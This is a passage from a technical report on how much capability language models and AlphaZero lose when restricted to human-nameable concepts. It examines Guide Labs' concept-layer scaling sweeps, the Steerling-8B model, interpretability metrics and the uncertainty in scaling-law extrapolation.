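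The part of AlphaZero's value estimate that human concepts fail to predict roughly measures what those concepts miss. It does not measure lost playing strength, because a prediction could be accurate for nearly all positions and wrong for the few that decide games. To measure lost strength, a researcher could replace AlphaZero's value estimate with the prediction from human concepts, leave the search unchanged, and play matches against the original. The result would depend on how much the program was allowed to search, since a deeper search can make up for a worse evaluation.

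### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that a human vocabulary would miss. They looked for directions in AlphaZero's representation that account for its plans. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several worse ones. The researchers solved for a direction along which the preferred line scored at least as high as the worse ones at every step, choosing the one with the fewest and smallest nonzero entries.

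In their preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for advanced concepts using only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. By the formula above, a 75-point lead gives an expected score of 0.61, but the preprint gives 0.68.

They first tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

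They then gave each remaining concept a novelty score. They ran 17,184 positions from human games and the same number from AlphaZero's own games through the network, and found the main directions in which each set of representations varies. If v is the concept's direction, u_i the main directions for human games and w_i those for AlphaZero's games, then

novelty = min ‖v − Σ β_i u_i‖² − min ‖v − Σ γ_i w_i‖²

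where each sum runs over the top k directions, and the minimum is over the weights β_i or γ_i. The score is positive when AlphaZero's games provide better building blocks for the concept than human games do. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both tests.

They also found that AlphaZero's games span more independent directions than human games in the network's later layers, with 8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in another. The board positions themselves did not span more directions in AlphaZero's games than in human games, so more varied positions do not explain the difference.

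Both comparisons use AlphaZero's representations of human games, not players' own concepts. A concept could look new because human games rarely reach the positions where it applies, even if grandmasters would understand it immediately. A concept that no player has ever noticed could look old because human games often contain the positions where AlphaZero sees it. The score therefore measures novelty relative to the games people play, which are only a rough guide to the concepts they have.

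In the last test, four top grandmasters, including former and current world champions, solved chess puzzles built from the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions, and then solved more puzzles. In one example, most players would continue an attack on Black's king by capturing with a rook, while AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. According to the preprint, all four improved at finding AlphaZero's moves, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans.

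This is limited evidence that people can learn some of the knowledge in a superhuman system. The study had only four players and compared each player with their own earlier results, so some of the improvement could come from practice with this kind of puzzle, or from expecting the best move to be surprising.

The improvement doesn't measure how much strength AlphaZero would lose by using only human concepts. Schut and colleagues point out that superhuman play can come from raw computation as well as from new knowledge, and a restriction on concepts would leave the computation in place. The study suggests that the loss depends on whether the vocabulary can grow. A list based on existing chess theory would exclude these concepts, but it might eventually include some of them if grandmasters could add to it. Many would be hard to name, though. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in the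 queen example as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify.

### Ceilings

The accuracy gap between two models shrinks as both approach the maximum score, and it would be zero if both scored perfectly, whatever the difference in their capability. On CIFAR-10, the concept model of Shi and colleagues scored only half a point below CLIP but made 25% more mistakes. On ImageNet, the gap was four times as large, at 2.0 points, but the concept model made only 12% more mistakes.

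Even a difficult test stops showing a capability gap once models can solve nearly all of its problems. A gap is also hard to see when scores are very low. On a test with 50 problems, a score of about 5% means two or three correct answers, so a restricted model with half the capability might get only one fewer. The test can show a difference only when scores fall between these extremes, and even then each answer changes the score by two percentage points.

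Accuracy gaps are risky to compare between model generations. Suppose a restriction always multiplies a model's odds of solving a problem by 0.61, and three successive generations score 5%, 50% and 98% without it. With the restriction, they score 3.1%, 38% and 96.8%. The gap is about 2 points, then 12, then 1, although the restriction has the same effect on the odds each time. Someone who compared only the first two generations would conclude that the capability cost was growing, while the last two alone would suggest that it was disappearing.

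Reporting the change in the odds of a correct answer, instead of the change in percentage points, removes this distortion if the restriction affects all problems about equally, but the odds become very uncertain when a model misses only one or two problems. Elo ratings already work this way, since a fixed difference in rating corresponds to a fixed ratio of expected points won to points lost. They also have no maximum, because a stronger program can always be the next opponent. However, frequent draws between strong chess programs compress the rating differences, and most language model tasks have no opponent.

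## Training matched models with and without a concept layer

Koh and colleagues trained their bird classifiers with and without a bottleneck at a single size. Testing whether the performance gap grows with size requires a rule for pairing models at each size. A concept layer adds compute, so a model with one takes more compute to train than a model with the same number of ordinary layers and no concept layer. Language model researchers usually deal with this by giving both models the same training compute.

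### Many model sizes on one budget

In an IsoFLOP sweep, researchers train models of many sizes with the same compute budget, so larger models train on less text. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs). With 10^20 FLOPs, an ordinary transformer with 198 million parameters can train on about 54 billion tokens, while one with 1.5 billion parameters can train on about 9 billion. Loss is higher for models that are too small or too large for the budget, so a plot of loss against the logarithm of model size is roughly U-shaped. The researchers fit a parabola to the points, and its lowest point estimates the best loss that the design can reach with that much compute. Repeating this at several budgets gives the best loss as a function of compute.

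The method suits the question because it counts the concept layer's compute toward the training budget. With the concept layer described below, the 198-million-parameter model trains on about 24% fewer tokens for the same compute budget, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 9% fewer. The method also compares each design at its own best size, because a comparison at a single size could favor one design.

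Madsen and colleagues ran such sweeps for models with and without a concept layer. They work at Guide Labs, which builds models with such a layer and serves one to customers, so they have an interest in the answer. They first published the study on the company's site in June 2026 and released a preprint in August.

The experiment included four families of models. The first is the standard autoregressive transformer, which predicts each token from the ones before it. The second is a causal diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens, working through the text in blocks of 64. The other two each add the same concept layer to one of these designs. All the models learned from the same web text, with the same optimizer and learning-rate schedule. Each family had four compute budgets, with four to six model sizes at each. The available sizes ranged from 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters,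 not counting the concept layer.

### What the concept layer does

The concept layer sits at the very end of the network, just before the output layer that turns a representation into a score for each possible next token. It splits the final representation h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 named concepts, and û is a weighted sum of directions for 101,196 unnamed ones that the model learns during training. The residual channel, ε, holds whatever the other two leave out. Since the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

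The names come from an automated pipeline called Atlas, which tags millions of documents, merges the tags into a library of concepts, and trains a small model to label new text with them. To check the library, Guide Labs showed annotators the words most typical of each of 100 sampled concepts, without the concept's name. In 55% of responses, annotators judged that the words formed a recognizable concept, and in 17% they judged the words incoherent or noisy. In a blind rating of names for 34 of the concepts, Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names averaged 3.50. The library is therefore broadly understandable, but people could not use some of its entries as concepts.

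Training adds three losses to the usual prediction loss. The first rewards the model for detecting the labeled concepts, the second trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones leave out, and the third discourages overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Madsen and colleagues also apply dropout to the residual channel, randomly removing part of it during training so that the model relies on it less.

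In the finished model, however, the three parts always add up to h, so the output layer receives the same vector it would receive without the split. The layers before it can also compute without restriction. The concept layer therefore influences the model during training but doesn't limit what information reaches the output.

### The fitted curves

Madsen and colleagues fitted power laws to the best model size P\* and the best loss L\* at each compute budget C:

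P\*(C) = a_P · C^(α_P)
L\*(C) = a_L · C^(α_L)

These laws have no irreducible loss, so they estimated that separately, by fitting all the models in a family to

L(P, D) = L∞ + A_P / P^α + A_D / D^β

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The same fit gives an exponent for how fast the best number of training tokens grows with compute. The table shows the results, with 90% intervals in brackets.

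| Family | Exponent for model size | Exponent for training tokens | Exponent for loss | Irreducible loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 0.445 (0.409 to 0.559) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 0.524 (0.412 to 0.632) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 0.481 (0.370 to 0.643) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
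| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | 0.374 (0.204 to 0.548) | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

The 0.686 comes from the text of an appendix, but a table in the same appendix has 0.503, which doesn't fit the increase that the text describes. The diffusion losses are estimates of an upper bound on the true loss, and the fitted irreducible loss ranges from 1.9 to 3.4 depending on the estimation method. The diffusion losses are therefore comparable with each other but not with the autoregressive losses.

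Madsen and colleagues conclude that the concept layer shifts the exponents by a small, fixed amount for each type of model, and that the loss in capability does not grow with scale. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* similarly calls interpretability a "fixed tax".

### Whether the offset is fixed

The ratio of the concept model's loss to the ordinary model's stays constant as compute grows only if their power laws have equal exponents. If both power laws held, this ratio would fall by about 2% for every tenfold increase in compute in the autoregressive pair and by about 4% in the diffusion pair. The concept models would start with higher loss but eventually reach lower loss than the ordinary ones.

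Madsen and colleagues don't expect the concept models to overtake the models without a concept layer. They attribute the steeper curves to the concept library, which is the same size in every concept model. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest concept model and, by their formula for compute, takes about two thirds of its operations. This raises the smallest models' loss, which makes the curve look steeper than it would be at larger sizes. At 8 billion parameters, the layer's share is 4%, and they expect it to fall below 1% in the largest models now in use.

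This is a good argument that the layer's own compute becomes unimportant. But it also makes the sweep a poor test for any other drawback. If restricting a model to concepts did more harm at larger sizes, the layer's shrinking share of compute would work in the opposite direction, and the sweep would measure only the combined effect.

The fitted irreducible loss is also about 0.7 nats lower with the concept layer in both pairs, even though an ideal model with the layer cannot predict better than an ideal model without one. The intervals are wide and overlap, so we can probably infer little from the fits about what would happen with far more compute.

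The compute sweeps also cover less than the three orders of magnitude that Madsen and colleagues describe. The budgets they list run from 6 × 10^18 to 10^20 operations for the ordinary families and from 10^19 to about 3 × 10^20 for the concept families. The two ranges overlap only between about 10^19 and 10^20, a factor of ten.

They also make the size of the offset hard to see, because they plot the best losses of the four families but summarize the comparison by the change in exponents rather than the gap in nats or compute. Small differences in loss correspond to large differences in compute. With an exponent of −0.060, a loss 1% higher is equivalent to training with about 15% less compute, and a loss 5% higher to about 56% less.

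Finally, the fixed offset depends on the concept library staying the same size, and Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept currently adds two vectors as long as the model's representation, which has 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter model. A million named concepts would add about 8.2 billion parameters, doubling the model's size. A more compact design, like the one they use for the unnamed concepts, could avoid most of this growth, but they have not tested whether it would keep the named concepts as accurate.

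### Predicting the 8-billion-parameter model

Guide Labs also trained a larger diffusion model with a concept layer, Steerling-8B, on 1.35 trillion tokens. Training used 7.6 × 10^22 operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweeps. Madsen and colleagues predicted Steerling-8B's loss from the small models. The fit with an irreducible loss predicted 2.61 nats, and a plain power law predicted about 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72.

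They present the error of 0.11 nats as a success, and it is a fairly good prediction over such a long extrapolation. But going by the slope fitted to the small models, this error, a loss 4% higher than predicted, is equivalent to training with a little over half the compute. The curve should be flatter at this scale, which would make the equivalent compute even lower.

Two differences in training make the error hard to interpret. The small models learned only from web pages, while Steerling-8B also learned from synthetic question-and-answer text, academic papers, mathematics and code. Steerling-8B's developers also hid a growing share of the tokens as training went on, up to about 80%, whereas they trained the small models on a constant mix of easy and hard examples. Madsen and colleagues later called the schedule for Steerling-8B too aggressive. The model's scores on MMLU, a test of general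 knowledge, peaked around the middle of the main training run and then fell by roughly a quarter. A final stage of 150 billion tokens, with a gentler schedule and more mathematics and code, reversed the drop.

A more basic problem is that no ordinary diffusion model of the same size exists for comparison. The loss predicted for Steerling-8B, 2.61 nats, came from smaller concept models, so it can be used to test whether their curve continues but not to measure the gap between concept models and ordinary ones. The curve fitted to ordinary diffusion models cannot be used to measure that gap either. Its irreducible loss is 2.658 nats, which implies that no ordinary model could reach 2.61 nats with any amount of compute. That cannot be right if the concept layer is a restriction. Measuring the gap at this size would require a matched ordinary model.

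### Four measures of interpretability

A concept layer could have almost no effect on capability because the model ignores it. Madsen and colleagues therefore measured four other properties in the same models:

- **Concept loss** measures how well the layer detects the concepts that Atlas assigned to a passage. The labels apply to a whole passage, so the model's score for a concept is the probability that it occurs in at least one of the tokens. Lower is better.
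- **Independence loss** measures how much the named part k̂ and the unnamed part û vary together. If they overlap, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for an output. Lower is better.
- **Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from the concepts and not the residual channel. Higher is better.
- **Known concept alignment** measures whether the tokens that a named concept makes more likely fit its name. Another language model rates the match from 1 to 5. Higher is better.

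All four improved with compute in both concept families. Madsen and colleagues also used the small models to predict the scores of Steerling-8B, once from compute alone and once from model size and number of tokens.

| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
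| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

The forecast for independence loss depends heavily on the fit. Steerling-8B's loss was lower than the first prediction and much higher than the second, although the second fit explained more of the variation among the small models. The loss rose to 2.863 after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions.

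The concept loss of 0.002 is hard to judge because almost every concept is absent from any one passage. If a typical passage had ten labels out of 33,732, a model that gave every concept the same small probability would score about 0.003. A small improvement on that baseline could still be useful, but a low loss doesn't by itself show that the layer detects the right concepts.

### What concept contribution counts

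Concept contribution is the closest of the four to a measure of how much the model uses its concepts. If W_y is the output layer's vector for the token y, the formula is

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

averaged over many predictions. For Steerling-8B it was 0.876, which sounds as if human concepts account for most of what the model does. But the top of the fraction includes the 101,196 unnamed concepts as well as the named ones. If the named concepts contributed 1 unit to a token's score, the unnamed ones 8 and the residual channel 1, the result would be 90%, even though only a tenth of the score came from anything with a name.

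The unnamed concepts may still have human meanings. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets them after training by finding the tokens that each one makes more likely. This method can fail in the same ways as naming the features of a sparse autoencoder. Training also rewards the unnamed concepts for reproducing whatever the named concepts miss, which makes them a natural place for the model to put information that has no name.

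The absolute values cause a second problem. Suppose the named concepts add 10 units to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 10, and the residual channel adds 3. The concepts cancel out, so the final score comes entirely from the residual channel, but the formula credits the concepts with 20/23, or 87%. The average doesn't show how often this happens. A more direct measure would be to switch off the unnamed concepts and the residual channel and count the predictions that stay the same, as the Sidechannel Independence Score does.

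### Removing the residual channel

The most useful experiment for estimating the capability loss is a small one in an appendix. Madsen and colleagues trained two versions of a diffusion model with about 1.5 billion parameters, one with the residual channel and one without it, in which the output layer received only k̂ + û.

The loss was higher throughout training without the residual channel. Accuracy on HellaSwag, where a model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of a passage, leveled off at about 0.31 without the channel and 0.36 with it. Random guessing would score 0.25, so removing the channel eliminated nearly half of the model's accuracy above chance. Concept contribution rose to 1.0, but only because the formula had no residual left to count.

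Madsen and colleagues kept the channel for this reason. They wrote that they were uncertain how the capability loss from removing it would compound at larger scale, so their scaling study leaves open the most important question for a strict restriction.

This experiment probably understates the loss from using named concepts alone, since the model still had all its unnamed concepts. But some of the damage may come from a limit on the unnamed part. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues built all 101,196 unnamed directions from only 256 underlying ones, so û could vary in just 256 of the representation's 2,304 dimensions. They also developed the training recipe for models that keep the channel, and a recipe designed for models without it could narrow the gap.

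In other experiments at the same size, changing the rest of the concept layer had little effect on capability while the channel was present. Increasing the number of unnamed concepts from three to five times the number of named ones made no measurable difference to capability. Building the unnamed directions from 256 underlying ones, instead of learning each separately, cut concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80 but left capability unchanged.

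The clearest example comes from how Madsen and colleagues trained the named concepts. Early in training, they replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels, then gradually let the model use its own predictions. In one version they kept using the true labels half the time, and in another they stopped using them altogether. Known concept alignment reached about 3.7 in the first version and 2.6 in the second. Loss and accuracy were the same in both, so a model can lose much of the connection between its concepts and their names without losing capability.

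The scaling study therefore shows that developers can train a language model to split its final representation into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder, and to put less weight on the remainder, without losing much capability over the tested range. This is useful because the split lets people see which named concepts contributed to an output. The study does not show that a model could work through named concepts alone without losing much capability, and the experiment without the residual channel suggests that it could not.

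### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (February 2026), reported that the model performed within range of models trained on two to seven times more data. Madsen and colleagues later reported that it came within about 10% of the average score of models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. The table shows each model's average score on seven tests, before any of the models was trained to follow instructions.

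| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

The six other models average 57.8%, so Steerling-8B is about 11% lower in relative terms. It beats the two weakest models and is 17% below the average of the other four. The gap was wider after all the models had learned to follow instructions. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on a different set of six tests, while the five models it was compared with averaged 45.4%.

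Steerling-8B did reasonably well given how much less compute it used. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of the concept layer from other differences between the models, such as their training text, age and design. Training text alone can make a very large difference. The final stage of training, which added mathematics and code, raised Steerling-8B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14.0% to 44.4%. A change that large would hide any plausible effect of the concept layer on this test.

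The scores may not be fully comparable either, since they come from different developers' reports. OLMo 2 scored 79.8% on a test of school science, while the other six models scored between 46% and 53%, which suggests that its developers ran the test differently.

### Checks by other researchers

Nobody outside Guide Labs appears to have repeated the paired sweeps. Several outside researchers have examined Steerling-8B, focusing mostly on whether its concepts affect its behavior.

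*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) describes Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, and classes it as a residual model. Barbiero and colleagues likewise list interpretable models separately from "residual interpretable" ones.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that the training could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This could happen through the residual channel. If someone changes a named concept's score and the model then recalculates the remainder, the remainder absorbs the whole change and the output stays the same. The change affects the output only if the remainder is held fixed or the change is made earlier in the network.

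Guide Labs makes such changes earlier in the network. To steer the model toward a concept, it adds the concept's direction to the representation at several layers, so that the later layers respond to it. This worked poorly at first, and about a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the researchers steered. Results improved after they added short training phases in which the model learned to respond to the added directions.

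Barbiero and colleagues found that this kind of steering can strongly change how much probability the model gives to the tokens associated with a group of concepts. Suppressing the group brought the probability close to zero, and adding it raised the probability to about the level of an ordinary concept bottleneck. This is good evidence that the concept directions affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence that the model relies on them when nobody intervenes. Barbiero and colleagues added the directions to early layers of Steerling-8B, while in the other models they changed only the concept scores.

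*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tried to correct errors using Steerling-8B's concepts and methods for interpreting an ordinary model. It concluded that such methods could not correct the errors even when the internal representations were nearly perfect. The paper describes Steerling-8B's 33,732 concepts as medical, but Guide Labs built the library from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. A library made for medicine might have worked better. The study does not compare Steerling-8B with a matched model that has no concept layer, so it does not measure lost capability.

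### Other restrictions on training

Barez and colleagues list several other ways to make a model more interpretable during training, including sparse features, sparse attention and sparse weights. In a weight-sparse transformer, most weights are zero, so each unit receives input from only a few others and people can trace a computation more easily.

An IsoFLOP sweep could also measure how much capability a weight-sparse model loses relative to an ordinary one, but that loss would come from restricting the model's connections, not its concepts. A unit with ten connections can still respond to a pattern that nobody has a word for. A weight-sparse model could therefore be much weaker than an ordinary one without using any more human concepts, so its loss in capability would not be a good estimate of the loss from a concept restriction.

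Backpack language models and PRISM also restrict what a model can use to make a prediction, but not to named concepts. Backpack models give each word a set of learned vectors for its different senses. PRISM builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. According to Madsen and colleagues, these models and earlier ones with concept bottlenecks are much smaller than Steerling-8B and have far fewer concepts.

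The most direct test would be a sweep in which one family of language models has only named concepts, with no unnamed concepts or residual channel. No such sweep appears to have been published. It would be hard to do well because the result would depend heavily on which concepts the library includes. A model limited to 33,732 topics could fail at grammar or arithmetic simply because the library lacked the necessary concepts.

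## Which metrics would reveal a growing cost

Even a sweep of models that use only named concepts could mislead if researchers reported the results in a unit whose meaning changes as models improve. Researchers designed most of the metrics in this report to compare explanations of a single model, and tracking a cost across several generations of models has different requirements.

### What a trend metric needs

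A metric that can show a trend in the cost should meet seven requirements:

- The unit has to keep its meaning. Nats per token do not if a new generation comes with a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose the old tokens average 4 bytes and the new ones 5. A restriction that loses the same information per byte then raises the loss by 0.100 nats per token in the old model and 0.125 in the new one. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares models from different developers in bits per byte, which avoids the problem.
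- The baseline has to stay put. If a better training recipe doubles what a unit of compute buys, a restricted model trained with the new recipe will look twice as good against ordinary models trained with the old one. A true compute-equivalent fraction of 41% would come out as 82%.
- There should be no ceiling, since a score near its maximum can hardly move.
- Information that travels through a residual channel has to count as part of the cost.
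- The experimenters need an explicit rule on whether the vocabulary may grow. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that larger models need larger dictionaries for the same error, so a fixed dictionary and a growing one could give opposite trends.
- The metric should respond when a model loses a rare skill.
- Researchers have to be able to afford enough data points to tell a trend from noise.

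The table applies these to the six kinds of measurement. The first column shows the information that the named concepts leave out, which researchers estimate from excess loss.

| Requirement | Missing information | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent fraction | Completeness score | Task gap | Matched training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable unit | Yes, per byte | No | Yes | No | In odds or Elo | Depends on the unit reported |
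| Fixed baseline | Yes | No | If recipes match | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| No ceiling | Yes | No | Yes | No | Elo only | Yes |
| Charge for the residual channel | Yes, by definition | No | No | In some versions | No | With an extra arm |
| Vocabulary rule | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | If set in advance |
| Rare skills | Weak | No | Weak | No | Yes, if tested | With task tests |
| Data points | Fairly easy | Easy | Needs a family of models | Easy | Noisy | Expensive |

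Loss recovered is the worst metric for revealing a growing cost. Its baseline is the loss of a damaged model, which varies widely even between layers and can change from one model generation to the next. Completeness scores at least specify a set of concepts, but they cannot rise much above 1, and the credit they give for partial information depends on how many answers are possible.

Missing information is defined only in terms of the named concepts, so in principle it accounts well for the residual channel and the vocabulary. In practice, researchers estimate it from a trained model's loss, and the estimate is too low if the model has a residual channel or its concept scores leak. The compute-equivalent fraction has the same weakness because it is calculated from the same excess loss. Neither metric alone is enough to show that a model is bypassing its concepts.

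Task gaps are the only measure here that responds directly to a lost skill, but they are also the noisiest. Results from matched training can be reported as excess loss, a compute-equivalent fraction or a task gap, and this choice can determine whether the capability cost seems to grow.

### Three generations with the same excess loss

In a hypothetical example, three generations of ordinary models are each trained with about ten times the compute of the one before. The irreducible loss is 1.7 nats, and the reducible loss is 1.0, then 0.7, then 0.5. The exponent b is 0.15, and deleting the representation raises the loss to 12 nats in every generation. A concept restriction always adds exactly 0.1 nats. The last row of the table instead shows the excess loss that would correspond to losing exactly half the compute in each generation.

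| | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, relative to generation 1 | 1 | 10.8 | 102 |
| Loss of the ordinary model (nats) | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Loss recovered, at 0.1 nats of excess loss | 98.92% | 98.96% | 98.98% |
| Compute-equivalent fraction, at 0.1 nats of excess loss | 53% | 41% | 30% |
| Excess loss if the fraction stayed at 50% (nats) | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.055 |

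The same restriction seems to get slightly better when measured by loss recovered, stay the same in nats, and get much worse in compute. Loss recovered rises only because the ordinary model improves while the damaged model's loss stays at 12 nats, which widens the gap in the denominator. The compute-equivalent fraction falls because the scaling curve flattens as models improve. In the last row, the restriction always loses half the compute, but measured in nats its effect appears to halve over two generations.

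The unit in which the gap stays constant also gives evidence about its cause. We would expect a constant excess in nats if the vocabulary left out a fixed amount of information. The restricted models' loss would then approach 1.8 nats instead of 1.7, and more compute could not take it lower. An ordinary model on this curve would reach 1.8 nats with about 4.6 million times the compute of generation 1. A constant compute fraction means that the restricted models approach the same floor as ordinary ones, and the restriction wastes a fixed share of their compute. The restricted models could also have the same floor but a smaller exponent. If their exponent were 0.14 instead of 0.15, the fraction would fall by about 14% with every tenfold increase in compute, for example from 50% to 43% to 37%.

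Whether the cost grows depends partly on the unit, and each unit suits a different question. The compute-equivalent fraction suits a developer who wants to know how far a restricted model would trail an unrestricted competitor. In the example, the restricted model is about a quarter of a generation behind at first and about half a generation behind by the third. Bits per byte suits someone who wants to know whether human concepts are missing more and more of what helps a model predict text, which in the example they are not. Measuring what users would notice requires scores on the tasks they care about, and loss recovered is not useful for any of these three questions.

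These are also reasons to distrust a bare claim that a cost is "fixed". Guide Labs' claim, for instance, rests on fitted exponents, and readers can't check it without knowing which quantity is supposed to stay fixed.

### When the loss falls on a few tokens

In the example so far, the excess loss is spread evenly over the text. If the restriction instead changed nothing for 99% of tokens and raised the loss on each of the other 1% by 2 nats, the average would rise by only 0.02 nats.

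On the affected tokens, a loss increase of 2 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by a factor of 7.4, for example from 90% to 12%. The model's chance of solving a problem that requires five such tokens to be right then falls from 59% to about 1 in 37,000. If the restriction had spread the same 0.02 nats over all tokens, each probability would have fallen by 2% of its value, which hardly anyone would notice.

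Loss recovered for the third generation would be 99.80% whether the loss was concentrated or spread out. The compute-equivalent fraction would also be the same in both cases, at 88%, 83% and 77% in the three generations. The fraction would show some cost, but a reader could mistake it for a mild general weakness when the model may have lost most of its mathematical ability. A completeness score based on top predictions would do no better. If the ordinary model's top prediction is right for half of all tokens, failing on 1% of tokens lowers accuracy by at most one point, and the score stays at 0.98 or above. Switching off a residual channel that served only these tokens would change about 1% of predictions, giving an independence score of 99%.

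Steerling-8B's training shows that a stable average loss can hide a decline in capability, although the concept layer did not cause this one. Madsen and colleagues saw the model's MMLU score fall in the second half of the main run while its validation loss held steady.

Task tests would catch a concentrated loss of capability only if they included the affected task. Breaking prediction loss down by token requires less foresight. One could compare two ordinary models from successive generations and select the tokens on which the newer model's loss is at least 1 nat lower. These tokens reflect what the new generation has learned. If the restricted version of the newer model does no better on them than the older ordinary model, the restriction has removed most of the progress, regardless of the average loss.

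Some tokens will look newly learned by chance, so researchers can choose the tokens with one pair of training runs and measure the loss on them with another pair. Two ordinary models trained from different random starting points will also disagree on some tokens, so researchers should measure that disagreement too. Only disagreement beyond that level is evidence that restricting a model to human concepts reduces its capability.

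Small models may score close to chance on hard tests even without a restriction. Madsen and colleagues therefore use a continuous version of MMLU in their experiments at 1.5 billion parameters. For each four-way question, they divide the probability the model gives to the right letter by the total for all four letters, then take the logarithm. An even guess scores −1.39 and a certain correct answer scores 0. This score can improve well before accuracy does, so it could show a gap between restricted and ordinary models at sizes where both are near 25% accuracy.

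### Uncertainty in the fitted curves

Compute equivalents usually rely on a fitted scaling law, and the least certain part of the fit is the irreducible loss. DeepMind trained over 400 language models for its 2022 Chinchilla study and estimated this loss at 1.69 nats. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published plot, fitted the same formula, and got 1.82 nats with a standard error of 0.03. DeepMind's optimizer had stopped too early, which also made its confidence intervals far too narrow. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, intervals that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs.

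An error in the irreducible loss distorts the fraction most in the latest generation, where the reducible loss is smallest. In the example above, moving the irreducible loss up or down by 0.03 nats puts the first generation's fraction between 52% and 54%, and the third's between 28% and 32%. Guide Labs' 90% interval for its ordinary autoregressive models is much wider, from 1.52 to 1.93 nats. With that range, the third generation's fraction could be from 12% to 40%.

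Those ranges hold the exponent at 0.15. Refitting the exponent for each assumed floor cancels most of the error, as the earlier section on compute equivalents explained, but only within the range of the data. At the frontier, the choice of floor still matters. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* extrapolates a floor of 0.593 bits per byte, but also tries 0.638, the loss of the best model it measured, Kimi-K2-Base. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has a loss of 0.682, so its reducible loss is about twice as large under the lower floor as under the higher one. Kimi-K2-Base has no reducible loss under the higher floor, so its loss cannot be converted to compute.

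Estimates of required compute become far less certain when extrapolated. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the standard five-parameter law to four published sets of training runs in the usual way, then searched for other parameter values that fitted the same runs at least as well. When extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute, equally good fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given target loss.

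Part of this came from poor optimization, because the usual procedure does not guarantee the best fit. On the four sets of runs, its fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But Mlodozeniec and Frei also built an artificial example in which two fits, both within 1% of the best possible, still disagreed by a factor of 75. To address this, they propose an algorithm that divides the space of parameters into boxes, calculates the lowest error any fit in each box could have, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit. The remaining boxes give a guaranteed range of predictions. Computing each endpoint of the range takes under a minute for laws with three parameters, but for five parameters at tight tolerances it exceeded their computing budget.

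To predict the loss of Steerling-8B, Guide Labs extrapolated about 250 times beyond its largest sweep, close to the distance that Mlodozeniec and Frei tested. If the compute-equivalent fraction at that size is estimated from small ordinary models, the error could easily exceed any plausible effect of the concepts. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes how uncertainty in the exponent widens the forecast range in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the pilot runs, and how estimating the floor adds more uncertainty.

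A scaling law that fits closely overall can still be inaccurate at the edges of the range it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026) fitted the standard law to two grids of training runs and explained over 99% of the variation in loss. But at the edges of the grids, its errors were several times larger than those of a law that includes an interaction between model size and data.

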